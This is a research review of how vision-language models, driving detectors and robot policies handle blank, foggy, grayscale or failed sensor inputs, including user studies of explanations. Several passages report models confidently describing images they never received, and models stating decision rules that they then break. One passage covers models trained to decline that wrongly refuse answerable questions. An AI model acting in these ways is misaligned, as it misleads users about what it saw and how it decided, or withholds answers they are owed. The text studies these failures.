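A study should count refusals separately from wrong answers, on both answerable and unanswerable questions. *Dr. No* (2026), which tries to make VLMs decline unanswerable questions, uses a combined measure called dual accuracy. A model gets credit only if it answers the solvable version of a question correctly and declines the unsolvable version, so a model that always refuses or never refuses scores zero.

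#### Missing and blank images

*OneScene-Bench* (2026) withheld the images from 1,300 questions about scenes and counted a refusal only when a model explicitly stated that it needed the visual information. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial reasoning but only 21 of 700 about counting. A study that tested Gemma on only one of these kinds of question would get a misleading refusal rate.

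Models may also describe the picture they did not receive. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) asked a model to decide whether a statement fitted an image, but gave it a black one. The model described a person washing dishes at a sink in one explanation, though in other replies it correctly said that the image did not settle the matter. Accuracy was only slightly lower than with the real pictures, so the score alone gave little sign of the problem.

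*MIRAGE* (2026) found that descriptions of missing images did not differ noticeably from descriptions of real ones. Visual detail in an explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image to identify cases where the model did not use it. The paper describes this comparison as only a proxy, since nobody can tell from one answer whether the model used the image.

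Models can invent answers about a blank image even when their internal activity contains the information that it is blank. *To See or To Please* (2026) replaced real images with blank ones for nine models, which invented answers between 1.1% and 99.4% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. These could distinguish blank from real images at every layer, even in models that nearly always invented an answer. The experiment does not establish whether the models use that information when choosing a reply.

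#### Images that gradually become unreadable

Blank images are an extreme case. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to outdoor photographs in steps. They then drew a red box around one object, after the fog so that the box stayed visible, and asked five small VLMs to identify the object from four options.

The fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A point $z$ metres away keeps a share $t = e^{-3.912z/V}$ of its original light, and gray fog supplies the rest. Here $V$ is the visibility in metres. For an object 13.8 metres away, the typical depth in these scenes, $t$ is about 81% at a visibility of 250 metres, 3% at 15.6 metres, and effectively zero in the densest fog, where visibility is 1.95 metres.

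Accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres, depending on the model. In the densest fog, four of the five models did no better than chance but remained confident. The average probability of their chosen option was 68 to 84%, and the confidence they stated when asked averaged 61 to 100%. The fifth model had low confidence throughout.

Fauzan and Surya then repeated the questions with an extra option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide." All the models began to choose it at about the visibility where their accuracy collapsed, or slightly earlier. When the option was "I don't know" instead, one model began to choose it only after visibility had fallen by about another third. The same model can therefore look overconfident or suitably cautious, depending on whether the option to decline includes a reason.

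The visibility figures in metres depend on depths that software estimated from single photographs. If every depth were wrong by the same factor, these figures would change, but the order in which accuracy and confidence fell would not. The models have only 2 to 5 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

#### Adding a way to decline

A system can check for a missing image before the model answers. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) replaces a missing image with a black one, and its filter for blank or noisy images then triggers a refusal. This should work well for lost files and dead cameras. But a test for blank images would probably miss a photo of a foggy street or a blurred sign, because its pixels still vary somewhat.

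Another option is to train the model to decline, which risks making it too cautious. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that its trained models wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of the time, depending on the configuration. Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers score free-form replies. In the same paper, two automated judging methods gave the untrained model accuracies of 55.2% and 49.0% on the same responses. A few hundred human ratings would show which method to trust.

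### Reading errors one by one

Counts show how often a model failed, but not what went wrong. Chen and colleagues inspected about 1,000 failed searches from two of their models, CLIP-ViT-L/14 and Qwen3-VL-Emb-2B. They found four common patterns:

- **Lost evidence:** strong overexposure hid a cat's face and fur, and the model returned an unrelated item.
- **Lost detail:** heavy compression blurred the label on a medicine box, and the model returned another box from the same brand family.
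- **Near-duplicates:** at a slightly lower resolution, the model returned the right phone in the wrong colour.
- **Background matches:** a mosaic covered a car key, and the model matched the background instead.

Each of the four mistakes counts as one error, but they call for different responses. The overexposed photograph of the cat calls for a refusal or a new photograph. The medicine box might need a model that preserves finer detail. For the phone, someone should check whether the colour matters to the user. The error on the car key shows that the model relies on the background.

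Chen and colleagues give no counts, so their inspection does not show how common each pattern is. They also included every search that failed on a degraded query, even if it had also failed on the clean one. CLIP-ViT-L/14 failed on about half of the clean queries, so many of the errors may have had nothing to do with the degradation. They could have avoided this problem by inspecting only the searches that succeeded on the clean query and failed on the degraded one.

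Chen and colleagues also had people check whether the target was still identifiable in 750 images at the highest severity. The reviewers could identify it in 95% of the images with compression, motion blur or rotation, but in only 10% of those with mosaics, watermarks, low light, downscaling or cropping. The average search score combined both groups, but Chen and colleagues conclude that failures in the first group reflect weak robustness, while most of the second group tests whether the question can still be answered.

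A small inspection is enough for most studies:

1. Draw 100 right-to-wrong cases at random, spread over the degradations and severities in proportion to how often the losses occurred.
2. Mix in 30 cases in which a placebo change caused the loss, and hide which is which. If readers find "lost evidence" just as often in these, their categories are too loose.
3. Have two people check whether each question is still answerable, as in the relabelling procedure, before they see the model's reply.
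4. Then have them classify the error, and report how often they agreed before discussing it.
5. Read 30 of the wrong-to-right cases as well, to see whether the model had a visible reason for its new answer or simply guessed.

In a sample of 100 losses, a pattern that accounts for 20% of the cases probably accounts for between 12% and 28% of all losses. That is too imprecise to rank causes that are similarly common, but it is enough to show whether most of the "errors" came from pictures that nobody could read.

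## Using errors of known cause to test people and explanations

Sieker and colleagues expected explanations to help people notice a system's weaknesses, and tested this with models that had lost access to colour. Instead, people who read the explanations gave the models higher ratings, even for recognising colours.

The study used three models. NLX-GPT answered questions about both the photographs in VQA-X and the artificial scenes in CLEVR-X. PJ-X answered only VQA-X questions, and Uni-NLX only CLEVR-X questions. Each of the four model-dataset pairs supplied 32 of the 128 items, half with colour input and half with grayscale.

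Participants always saw the picture in colour, even when the model had received it in gray, and nobody told them that some inputs were gray. One group of 80 people saw the question and the model's answer, and another 80 also saw the model's explanation. Each person judged 32 items from a mixture of models, datasets and input types, and every item received 20 judgments per group.

Participants first marked whether the answer was correct. They then rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, understood the general scene, and was competent overall. The group that saw explanations also rated how fluent each explanation was and how well it fitted the answer and the picture.

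### How explanations changed the ratings

With grayscale input, mean ratings for colour recognition ranged from 1.69 to 1.84 without explanations and from 1.93 to 2.36 with them. The other ratings were also higher with explanations. The table gives averages over the four combinations of model and dataset.

| Rating | Grayscale, answer only | Grayscale, with explanation | Colour, answer only | Colour, with explanation |
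|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.74 | 2.20 | 4.45 | 4.43 |
| Shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 | 4.44 | 4.42 |
| Materials | 1.88 | 2.52 | 4.32 | 4.38 |
| General scene | 1.96 | 2.44 | 4.48 | 4.40 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 | 4.48 | 4.29 |

The explanations did not persuade people that wrong answers were right. With grayscale input, participants marked the answer as wrong in 88% of judgments without an explanation and 90% with one. Those who saw explanations also noticed that they did not fit the pictures, rating the fit at only 1.53 to 2.02 on average. Yet they rated colour recognition higher than the group that saw no explanations.

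The season example suggests a reason. Participants who looked at the colour photograph could see that the trees were green, which matched NLX-GPT's explanation. To them, this was evidence that the system could see colour, and they had no way of knowing that it had guessed.

Developers often score explanations automatically with measures such as BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are. Here it compared each explanation with the dataset's reference explanations. Scores were 0.71 to 0.76 with colour input and 0.70 to 0.74 with grayscale, and the score for each combination of model and dataset changed by at most 0.02. But people's ratings of how well the explanation fitted the picture fell by 1.6 to 3.0 points. A developer who relied on BERTScore would have missed a fault that was obvious to people who could see the picture.

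### The hypotheses that failed

Sieker and colleagues had five hypotheses. One held without qualification: when people saw only the answers, they gave lower ratings for every ability with grayscale input than with colour. The others did worse:

- **Only colour and competence should fall when people see explanations.** Ratings for shapes, materials and the general scene fell as well.
- **Without explanations, people should rate all abilities about equally.** They already rated colour recognition significantly lower than the other three abilities.
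- **With explanations, people should rate colour lowest.** They did rate it below the other abilities, but since the same happened without explanations, Sieker and colleagues call this weak evidence.
- **Explanations should raise overall competence but not the colour rating.** Both rose.

People may have suspected a problem with colour recognition before reading any explanation, because some questions mentioned colour. For example, a wrong answer to the CLEVR-X question "Are there more large yellow shiny objects than metal things?" gives people a reason to doubt that the system recognises colour. Such questions are common in the CLEVR-X half of the items but rare in the VQA-X half.

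The published averages give this idea some support. Without explanations, people rated colour 0.33 points below the average of the other three abilities on CLEVR-X and 0.19 below it on VQA-X. With explanations, the gap grew to 0.65 on CLEVR-X and shrank to 0.09 on VQA-X. Explanations may have helped people single out colour in the simple scenes of CLEVR-X, even though they raised every rating. Sieker and colleagues did not test these gaps, and the datasets differ in more than their questions, so checking the pattern would require a new experiment.

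### What the comparisons can support

Because of the right-to-wrong filter, the colour and grayscale conditions differ in whether the answers are correct, as well as in colour. Lower ratings may only show that people rate a system lower after it makes a mistake. The filter also made the shape ratings unlikely to stay steady, because a wrong answer gives people reason to doubt that the system recognises shapes too.

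Comparing the two groups of participants avoids this problem because both groups judged the same wrong answers, so it gives better evidence that explanations raised the ratings. But the group with explanations also answered three extra questions before rating the system's abilities. One was about fluency, and the explanations for grayscale input averaged between 3.27 and 3.46 on it. Giving a fairly good mark for fluency may have made people more generous in their later ratings.

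Part of the increase may also be justified. Grayscale leaves shapes largely intact, so an explanation that correctly mentions a metal cube is evidence that the system recognises shapes. Only the higher colour rating is clearly a mistake, and a rating of 2.20 still means most people doubted the system's colour recognition. "Illusion of competence" is a strong term for an increase of about half a point near the bottom of the scale.

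Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations make a system look more competent regardless of how well it performs, but their results with colour input do not fit this. In that condition, overall competence was the only rating that differed significantly between the groups. They cite this difference as further support, although the average rating was lower with explanations (4.29) than without them (4.48). Most of the drop came from PJ-X, whose rating fell from 4.50 to 3.71. Sieker and colleagues think its explanations were worse than those of the other models, so a poor explanation can evidently make a correct system look less competent.

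The significance tests also overstate the evidence because they treat all ratings as independent, although each participant rated about 16 grayscale items. The difference of 0.46 points between two groups of 80 people may well be real, but the reported *p*-value, about 4 in a quadrillion, is too small.

Participants also never got to know one system, because Sieker and colleagues deliberately mixed the models and input types to keep people from getting used to one condition. Someone whose camera had broken would see the same fault repeatedly and could learn from the pattern. The study instead tests whether people can diagnose a fault from a single answer, which is harder.

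Sieker and colleagues name other limitations. They had few models to choose from because the code for several others was missing or did not run. They suggest that changing the images during training might produce deficiencies that are harder to spot. They also expect that other kinds of damage, such as changing the relative size of objects, could affect the ratings differently.

### Later tests of users

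The models are old (PJ-X dates from 2018, NLX-GPT from 2022 and Uni-NLX from 2023), and none is a general-purpose assistant of the kind people use in 2026. The later user studies described here use newer models, but they have different designs and don't degrade the image.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in the explanation instead. They paired each of 400 moral scenarios, consisting of an image and a text, with both a right and a wrong verdict. This pairing removes the link between faulty explanations and wrong answers that complicates the grayscale study. GPT-4V, an older VLM from OpenAI, wrote sound step-by-step explanations. The researchers left some unchanged and edited the rest to remove a necessary step or add a contradiction or an invented detail. Each of 800 participants judged one explanation.

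People reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with an omission. They also reported one in 16% of the sound explanations, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms. Trust, on a seven-point scale, averaged 3.23 for sound explanations, 2.86 for those with omissions and about 2.3 for those with contradictions or invented details. Confident wording made errors harder to notice, with people reporting 41% of them when the explanation sounded certain and 50% when it sounded cautious.

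Omissions are the closest match to the broken-camera case, because a system that cannot see colour and does not mention this limitation has left out the most important fact. But a step in a moral argument may be omitted because it seems too obvious to state, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Moral verdicts are also more open to dispute than the colour of a cylinder.

Participants in the grayscale study could check each answer against the picture. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not easily check. They gave high-school graduates difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, together with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong by design. The problems were text only. There were 25 people in each of five conditions, and each person judged eight answers. The share of answers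 they accepted can be worked out from the published results:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A case for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| A case for and against it | 68% | 47% |

When Palod and colleagues showed people a model's reasoning, nearly all the extra acceptance went to correct answers. This casts doubt on their conclusion that reasoning makes people accept a model's answers whether or not they are correct. Showing people the case for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but with only about 100 judgments of wrong answers per condition, a six-point difference could easily be chance.

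In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), participants judged answers without seeing the picture, like a blind person who asks a VLM about a photograph. Other models scored each explanation on the share of its visual claims that a VLM could confirm in the picture and on how well it ruled out the alternative answers. Showing participants the product of the two scores raised their accuracy in judging answers by 11.1 points on one question set and lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points.

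The errors in that study arose naturally, so the study does not show whether the scores would reveal a broken camera. The checking model would receive the same gray picture as the answering model. Chen and colleagues found in their canonical-colour test that small VLMs seldom answer "gray" about objects in grayscale images. A checker with that weakness might confirm that the trees are green.

Studies without known errors are harder to interpret. Truss (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people visual explanations of AI decisions, with and without text written by a multimodal model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. These increases are similar in size to those in the grayscale study, where people became more confident in an ability the systems had lost. Truss sees the increases as a benefit, and they may be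 one, but a researcher can't tell from ratings of perceived understanding without also knowing what the system can and cannot do.

### Whether models admit that evidence is missing

Users would not have to infer a fault if the system told them about it. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tests how often VLMs do this without being asked to. Its 300 test questions are about ordinary, undamaged photographs, and half cannot be answered from the picture. The test set excludes questions whose wording showed that they were unanswerable.

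When asked directly, eight open models declined to answer 11% of the unanswerable questions on average, and three closed models declined 16%. He and Chen then asked the models whether each question could be answered from the picture. The open models identified 78% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 95%. But the open models also rejected 23% of the questions they could have answered, and the closed models rejected 32%. A separate check before each answer would therefore catch most cases of missing evidence but also raise many false alarms.

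Withholding the image is a more extreme test. *MIRAGE* reports that frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, still confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time. The written reasoning often described an imagined picture that supported the answer, and did not mention the clues in the question that might have led to it. A user whose photograph failed to upload could not tell from such an explanation that the model had never received it.

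These results give little reason to expect that newer models will report a loss of colour on their own, although a missing image and a gray one are different faults, and a model might notice one but not the other. Measuring how often newer models report lost colour would require repeating the grayscale study with them.

### The rule a model states and the rule it follows

A model can also misdescribe how it decides, even when it has all the evidence. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) tested this with about 20,000 line drawings, colouring between 0 and 100% of each object's pixels. Some objects had their usual colour, such as a red ant, and some had a wrong one, such as a blue strawberry. For comparison, they included plain shapes such as pentagons, which have no usual colour.

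Nemitz and colleagues asked five VLMs to state a rule for what percentage of an object's pixels must be red before the object counts as red. They also asked "What color is the [object] in the image?" If a model's rule is $X$% and the drawing is $Y$% red, the model follows its rule when it answers "red" for $Y \geq X$ and "white" for $Y < X$. This measure only compares a model's answers with its own rule, so it doesn't require a correct answer for the colour of a half-red apple.

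The models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. Claude Opus 4.6 followed its rules most closely, but it still made some obvious mistakes. In one case it estimated that 15 to 25% of an apple was red (the true coverage was 10%), set the threshold at 30%, called the apple "predominantly white" and then answered "red".

The uncoloured drawings are closest to the grayscale test. All the models except Claude Opus 4.6 named a colour for 15 to 25% of the uncoloured objects. They did not do this for shapes, which suggests that their answers came from knowledge of the object. When the usual colour covered 20% of an object, all five models named that colour more than half the time, while people answered "white" about 70% of the time.

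According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with strong colour associations. That figure seems to describe the coverage levels with the most violations, because the detailed results show almost none when an object is fully coloured. Across all levels, the model's answers for objects in their usual colour differed from its rules by an average of about 25 percentage points.

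The rules also changed with the picture. Qwen3.5-9B set a threshold of about 30% when it saw an uncoloured object and more than 60% when it saw a fully coloured one. GPT-5's thresholds moved much less. When a model had to state the rule before it saw any image, the threshold no longer depended on how much of the object was coloured.

#### Are people more consistent?

Nemitz and colleagues also tested 173 people and conclude that people, unlike the models, follow their own rules, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. People who stated a rule at the start set the threshold at 60% coverage on average, but began to name the colour at about 33%. Those who stated it at the end set it at 52% and began to name the colour at about 26%. At the most difficult levels of coverage, people's answers matched their stated rules only about 30% of the time.

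The researchers attribute the mismatch to people's known tendency to overestimate by 10 to 20% how much of a picture a colour covers. That would explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The researchers then compared people's answers with the thresholds at which those people had actually switched, and the answers were consistent at least 80% of the time. But a threshold taken from people's answers is bound to fit those answers fairly well, and the main results use the thresholds that the models stated.

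Poor estimates could also explain some of the models' violations. When asked what percentage of an object was coloured, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B also overestimated it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini estimated it well, so poor estimates are a less likely explanation for their violations. People also chose their answers from three buttons, including "white". If the models had no such list, the buttons may have made "white" an easier answer for people.

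There is firmer evidence that familiar objects affect models and people differently. Drawings of objects contain more lines than plain shapes, so Nemitz and colleagues compared drawings with similar amounts of visible colour. All five models still followed their rules less often for objects in their usual colour than for shapes, by 5 to 32 points. People followed theirs two points more often for the objects, a difference that could be chance. Familiarity with an object apparently makes models, but not people, less likely to follow their rules.

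A researcher testing explanations should therefore vary the evidence in steps and see where the model's answers change, because asking the model for its rule is not enough.

### Repeating the grayscale study with current models

A new version could avoid the main problems of the 2024 study without becoming much larger:

1. Use a current VLM and at least two faults that damage different abilities, such as grayscale for colour and a distortion for shape. Confirm in a pilot that each fault mainly affects the intended ability.
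2. Include right and wrong answers in the same proportion for every fault, and for a system with no fault. People then cannot identify the fault from the number of mistakes.
3. Give each participant one system with one fault throughout, as they would have with a broken camera.
4. Ask the participant at the end to choose the fault from a list that includes "nothing is wrong" and "I cannot tell". Use the same questions, in the same order, with and without explanations.
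5. Count each participant once in the analysis. If 25% of people can name the fault from the answers alone and 40% can with explanations, a study needs about 150 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
6. Add a group that reads honest explanations written by the researchers, such as "The image has no colour, so I am guessing that the trees are green." If these people cannot name the fault either, the problem lies in the task or the questionnaire, and the study says little about the model's own explanations.

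## Simulating faulty sensors in vehicles and robots

Sieker and colleagues used single photographs to imitate a broken camera. A vehicle or robot receives a stream of readings from several sensors and acts on them many times a second. A fault in one sensor can therefore change where the machine goes, what it touches and what its other sensors record next.

### Writing a fault as an operation on data

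To simulate a fault, software takes the reading from a working sensor and computes what a faulty one would have delivered. Two camera faults are especially simple. In a blackout, every pixel turns black. In a freeze, the model keeps receiving the frame captured when the fault began. If $I_t$ is the true image at time $t$ and the fault starts at $t_0$, then from $t_0$ onwards the model receives

$$\tilde I_t = 0 \ \text{ (blackout)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde I_t = I_{t_0} \ \text{ (freeze)}.$$

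A laser scanner, or LiDAR, times the reflections of light pulses and returns a list of points in space. Simulated faults delete, move or add points. Simulating lost laser beams removes the points those beams would have measured, and narrowing the field of view removes every point outside a certain angle. Simulated rain can delete random points and shift the rest slightly, while snow also adds false ones.

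Even when each sensor works perfectly, the sensors can be misaligned with each other. If the system has recorded the wrong position or angle for a scanner, it places every point $p$ at $Rp + v$, where $R$ is a small rotation and $v$ a small shift. A one-degree rotation moves a point that is 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres. Misalignment in time pairs a current image with an older scan. If a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds offsets the scan from the image by 1.5 metres.

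#### Ten faults for numerical sensors

MuViS-C, a benchmark for virtual sensors by Brandt and colleagues, includes formulas for ten sensor faults. A virtual sensor is a model that estimates something hard to measure, such as the temperature of a tyre, from other readings. The benchmark's nine datasets cover subjects such as air quality, heart rate, battery charge and racing cars.

The formulas use standardised readings, so 0 is a sensor's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Severity $s$ runs from 0 to 1, and $k = 3$ sets the largest disturbance. The fraction $\tau$ rises from 0 to 1 over the stretch of data the model processes at once.

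| Fault | What the model receives instead of $x_t$ |
|---|---|
| Bias | $x_t + sk$ |
| Noise | $x_t$ plus random noise with standard deviation $sk$ |
| Scaling | $x_t\,(1 + s(k-1))$ |
| Time-varying scaling | $x_t\,(1 + s(k-1)\tau)$ |
| Linear drift | $x_t + sk\tau$ |
| Non-linear drift | $x_t + sk\tau^2$ |
| Outliers | $x_t$, with a random jump of up to $\pm k$ at a share $0.3s$ of the readings |
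| Hard trimming | $x_t$, cut off at $\pm(1-s)k$ |
| Soft trimming | $x_t$, with any excess beyond $\pm(1-s)k$ shrunk to 40% |
| Hard fault | $sk$, whatever the true reading |

Suppose a thermometer's readings average 20 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C. At a severity of 0.2, a bias adds 3 °C to every reading. With linear drift, the error grows from zero to 3 °C by the end of the stretch. A hard fault fixes every reading at 23 °C.

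Brandt and colleagues tested each fault at 20 severities. Hard faults raised the error most, by 92% on average, while soft trimming raised it by only 7%. Even at a nominally mild severity of 0.05, a hard fault stops the reading from responding to the world.

This affects one of the benchmark's measures, the lowest severity at which any fault in any sensor makes a model no better than always guessing the average. On one set of racing data, three of the six standard models reached that point at a severity of 0.05. This could mean that a tiny disturbance ruins their estimates, or only that they depend heavily on one sensor and a hard fault removed it. Reporting the measure separately for each fault would distinguish the two explanations.

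Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue is not exhaustive, that only one sensor fails at a time, and that they tested methods of improving robustness on a single type of model. They also kept $k$ at 3 throughout, so another value might change the rankings. The benchmark contains only numerical readings, with no images or laser scans. Its hard fault also differs from a freeze, because a frozen sensor repeats a recent correct reading, which may still look plausible.

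The benchmark also suggests how much a reliable fault detector would help. One model was trained with randomly blanked sensors, and its error across the ten faults averaged 48% higher than on clean data. When the researchers assumed that a detector had found the faulty sensor and replaced its readings with their average, the error was only 3.4% higher than on clean data. Training with blanked sensors made the model somewhat less accurate on clean data.

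### Why a damaged sensor can be worse than none

Cameras capture appearance well but do not measure distance, whereas laser scanners measure distance precisely but record little of an object's appearance. Self-driving systems therefore often combine them. BEVFusion, a well-known detector from 2023, does this in three steps:

1. Separate networks extract features from the camera images and the laser points.
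2. The detector places both sets of features on a grid that represents the road from above. For the images, it first has to estimate depth.
3. It joins the two sets of features in each grid cell, and a shared network uses them to locate cars, pedestrians and other objects.

The shared network was trained on data from working sensors. If fog hides the road from the cameras, the camera features still enter every cell of the grid, and nothing marks them as unreliable. They can obscure good evidence from the laser scanner. Leaving the cameras out would help only if the network can work without them.

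#### Results on MultiCorrupt

In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) trained a version of BEVFusion to handle missing sensors. The model averages the camera and laser scanner features when both sensors are present and passes on the remaining features when one is missing. They trained it on every example with both sensors, with the laser scanner alone and with the cameras alone.

They tested it on MultiCorrupt, which adds artificial faults at three severities to the nuScenes dataset. nuScenes contains 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam laser scanner. The table gives the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both the share of objects found and the errors in properties such as their position and size.

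| Input | BEVFusion | SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors, clean | 0.703 | 0.697 |
| Cameras missing | 0.536 | 0.696 |
| Laser scanner missing | 0.107 | 0.244 |
| Fog, mild | 0.648 | 0.646 |
| Fog, severe | 0.345 | 0.357 |
| Motion blur, mild | 0.669 | 0.663 |
| Motion blur, severe | 0.499 | 0.520 |
| Lost laser beams, severe | 0.305 | 0.319 |
| Misaligned in space, severe | 0.424 | 0.441 |
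| Misaligned in time, severe | 0.468 | 0.471 |

BEVFusion scored 0.345 in severe fog but 0.536 with no cameras. For SB-BEVFusion, even mild fog or blur was worse than having no cameras. Its training did not help because it leaves out a sensor only when that sensor is missing, and a foggy camera still counts as present. Essl and colleagues label the fog as a camera fault, but they don't specify whether the fog or the blur also changes the laser points. If either does, the damaged cameras caused only part of the loss.

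The laser scanner shows the opposite pattern. Both detectors did better with most of its beams missing than with no scanner, because the cameras alone were a poor substitute. Missing beams also leave gaps in the data rather than adding false readings. Whether a system should ignore a damaged sensor therefore depends on how misleading its data is and how well the other sensors can replace it.

Essl and colleagues summarise robustness by dividing each score under a fault by the clean score and averaging the results. They report 0.768 for SB-BEVFusion, 0.766 for UniBEV and 0.749 for BEVFusion. But dividing the individual scores they publish for SB-BEVFusion by its clean score of 0.697 gives an average of 0.763, which would put it just behind UniBEV. The measure also favours detectors with low clean scores. For example, UniBEV ranks above BEVFusion even though its average score under the faults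 is slightly lower (0.525 against 0.527).

#### Results on nuScenes-R

*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested three detectors, including two versions of BEVFusion, on nuScenes-R, another set of faults for the same drives. The faults include a complete loss of the laser scanner, a narrowed field of view, lost beams, missing camera views and missing reflections from objects.

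With working cameras but no laser scanner, all three detectors scored 0.0 on mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. Essl and colleagues got a similar result with BEVFusion, which scored 1.1 without its scanner. Losing the cameras did less harm. Zhang and colleagues think this is partly because training makes the detector rely on the laser scanner and neglect the cameras.

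Their remedy, Grace-BEV, processes the images in two ways. One uses the laser scanner to help place image features on the grid, and the other uses the images alone. A small network looks at the laser features and chooses a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$F_{\text{image}} = \alpha F_{\text{with laser}} + (1-\alpha) F_{\text{images only}}.$$

A second component then adjusts how strongly the image and laser features affect each cell. The detector first trains on images alone. It then trains with both sensors half of the time, with only the cameras a quarter of the time, and with only the laser scanner the remaining quarter.

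Grace-BEV raised the score without a laser scanner from 0.0 to as much as 34.7, and the score on clean inputs by up to 1.4 points. But it was trained on exactly this fault, so the recovery doesn't show that it can handle an unfamiliar one. Zhang and colleagues caution that $\alpha$ does not estimate the scanner's reliability, so an engineer could not use a low value alone as a fault alarm.

### Text, images and sound

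The comparison between a damaged and a missing input also applies to models that answer questions about videos. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, define a measure for it:

$$M_m = \text{accuracy without input } m - \text{accuracy with } m \text{ damaged}.$$

A positive value means the damaged input did more harm than no input. The same subtraction, using detection scores instead of accuracy, would give severe fog a value of 0.19 for BEVFusion's cameras.

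Fourteen models that take text, images and sound, six of them from Google's Gemini family, were tested on 273 multiple-choice items from three existing benchmarks. Kang and colleagues applied 14 kinds of damage at four severities, such as deleting words, adding noise to video frames and muting part of the soundtrack, but left the answer options unchanged.

Deleting or shuffling words, adding visual noise and removing sound reduced accuracy the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 84% of the clean items correctly, 73% with many words deleted, 74% with heavy visual noise and 79% with part of the sound removed. Low resolution and defocus blur had little effect on most models. The more accurate models were not clearly more robust, as heavy noise lowered scores by an average of 11.6 points for the Gemini models and 11.3 for the other eight.

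When Kang and colleagues combined heavy visual noise with deleted words, all 14 models did worse with a few words missing than with many. They suggest that obvious damage to the text may change how much a model relies on the picture, but did not test this. For the four models with detailed results, the difference was only 1 to 3 points. All the models answered the same 273 items and several are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

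Some of the results for combined damage are hard to believe. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73% with many words deleted, but 78% when heavy visual noise was added as well. The noise is unlikely to have helped. The two scores may come from different items, because reviewers removed damaged versions that people could no longer interpret. At the highest severity, they kept only 64% of the damaged images and sounds, and only 17% of the images with covered regions. The remaining items are probably easier, so Kang and colleagues treat the results for the kinds of damage most affected by these removals as conservative.

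### When a robot's camera goes dark or freezes

A robot's mistake can do physical damage, unlike a wrong answer about a video. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared camera blackouts and freezes in two vision-language-action models (VLAs), Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T.

The robots performed tasks in LIBERO, a simulated set of household-style jobs such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Each robot had a scene camera that viewed the whole workspace and a wrist camera that moved with its hand. Suh and colleagues damaged only one camera at a time. The fault started either at the beginning of the attempt or shortly after the gripper closed, and it lasted until the attempt ended.

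They also trained each model with and without proprioception, the robot's readings of its own position. These readings give the position and angle of the hand and the positions of its two fingers. The results below are for models with proprioception unless otherwise noted.

π0.5 succeeded in 93% of attempts with clean images, averaged over three groups of tasks. When a camera was faulty from the start, its success rate fell to 29% with a dark scene camera, 13% with a dark wrist camera, 6% with a frozen scene camera and 4% with a frozen wrist camera. GR00T succeeded more often than π0.5 with a dark scene camera (52%) but never succeeded with a frozen wrist camera.

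#### Similar failures, different damage

Success rates are similar under the two wrist faults, so Suh and colleagues also recorded physical harm on one of the three groups of tasks, with 150 attempts per condition. They counted an object as disturbed if it was not part of the task and the robot moved it more than 2 centimetres. They counted force as sustained if it exceeded 100 newtons for at least five steps, or about a quarter of a second.

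The table shows the percentage of attempts for π0.5. In each cell, the first figure is for a fault present from the start and the second is for a fault that began after the gripper closed.

| Camera input | Success | Object disturbed | Sustained force | Joint too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.3 / 95.3 | 2.0 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Scene camera dark | 23.3 / 66.0 | 14.0 / 6.7 | 1.3 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
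| Scene camera frozen | 2.7 / 6.7 | 39.3 / 12.7 | 36.7 / 0.7 | 85.3 / 41.3 |
| Wrist camera dark | 21.3 / 77.3 | 5.3 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0 / 69.3 | 42.7 / 5.3 | 36.0 / 2.0 | 38.0 / 6.7 |

When the wrist camera failed at the start, the robot succeeded in 21.3% of attempts with a dark image and 0% with a frozen one. It disturbed other objects in 5.3% of attempts with the dark image and 42.7% with the frozen one, and was in contact with them 1.4% and 19.5% of the time, respectively. The force figures should be interpreted cautiously because they include contact between parts of the robot itself.

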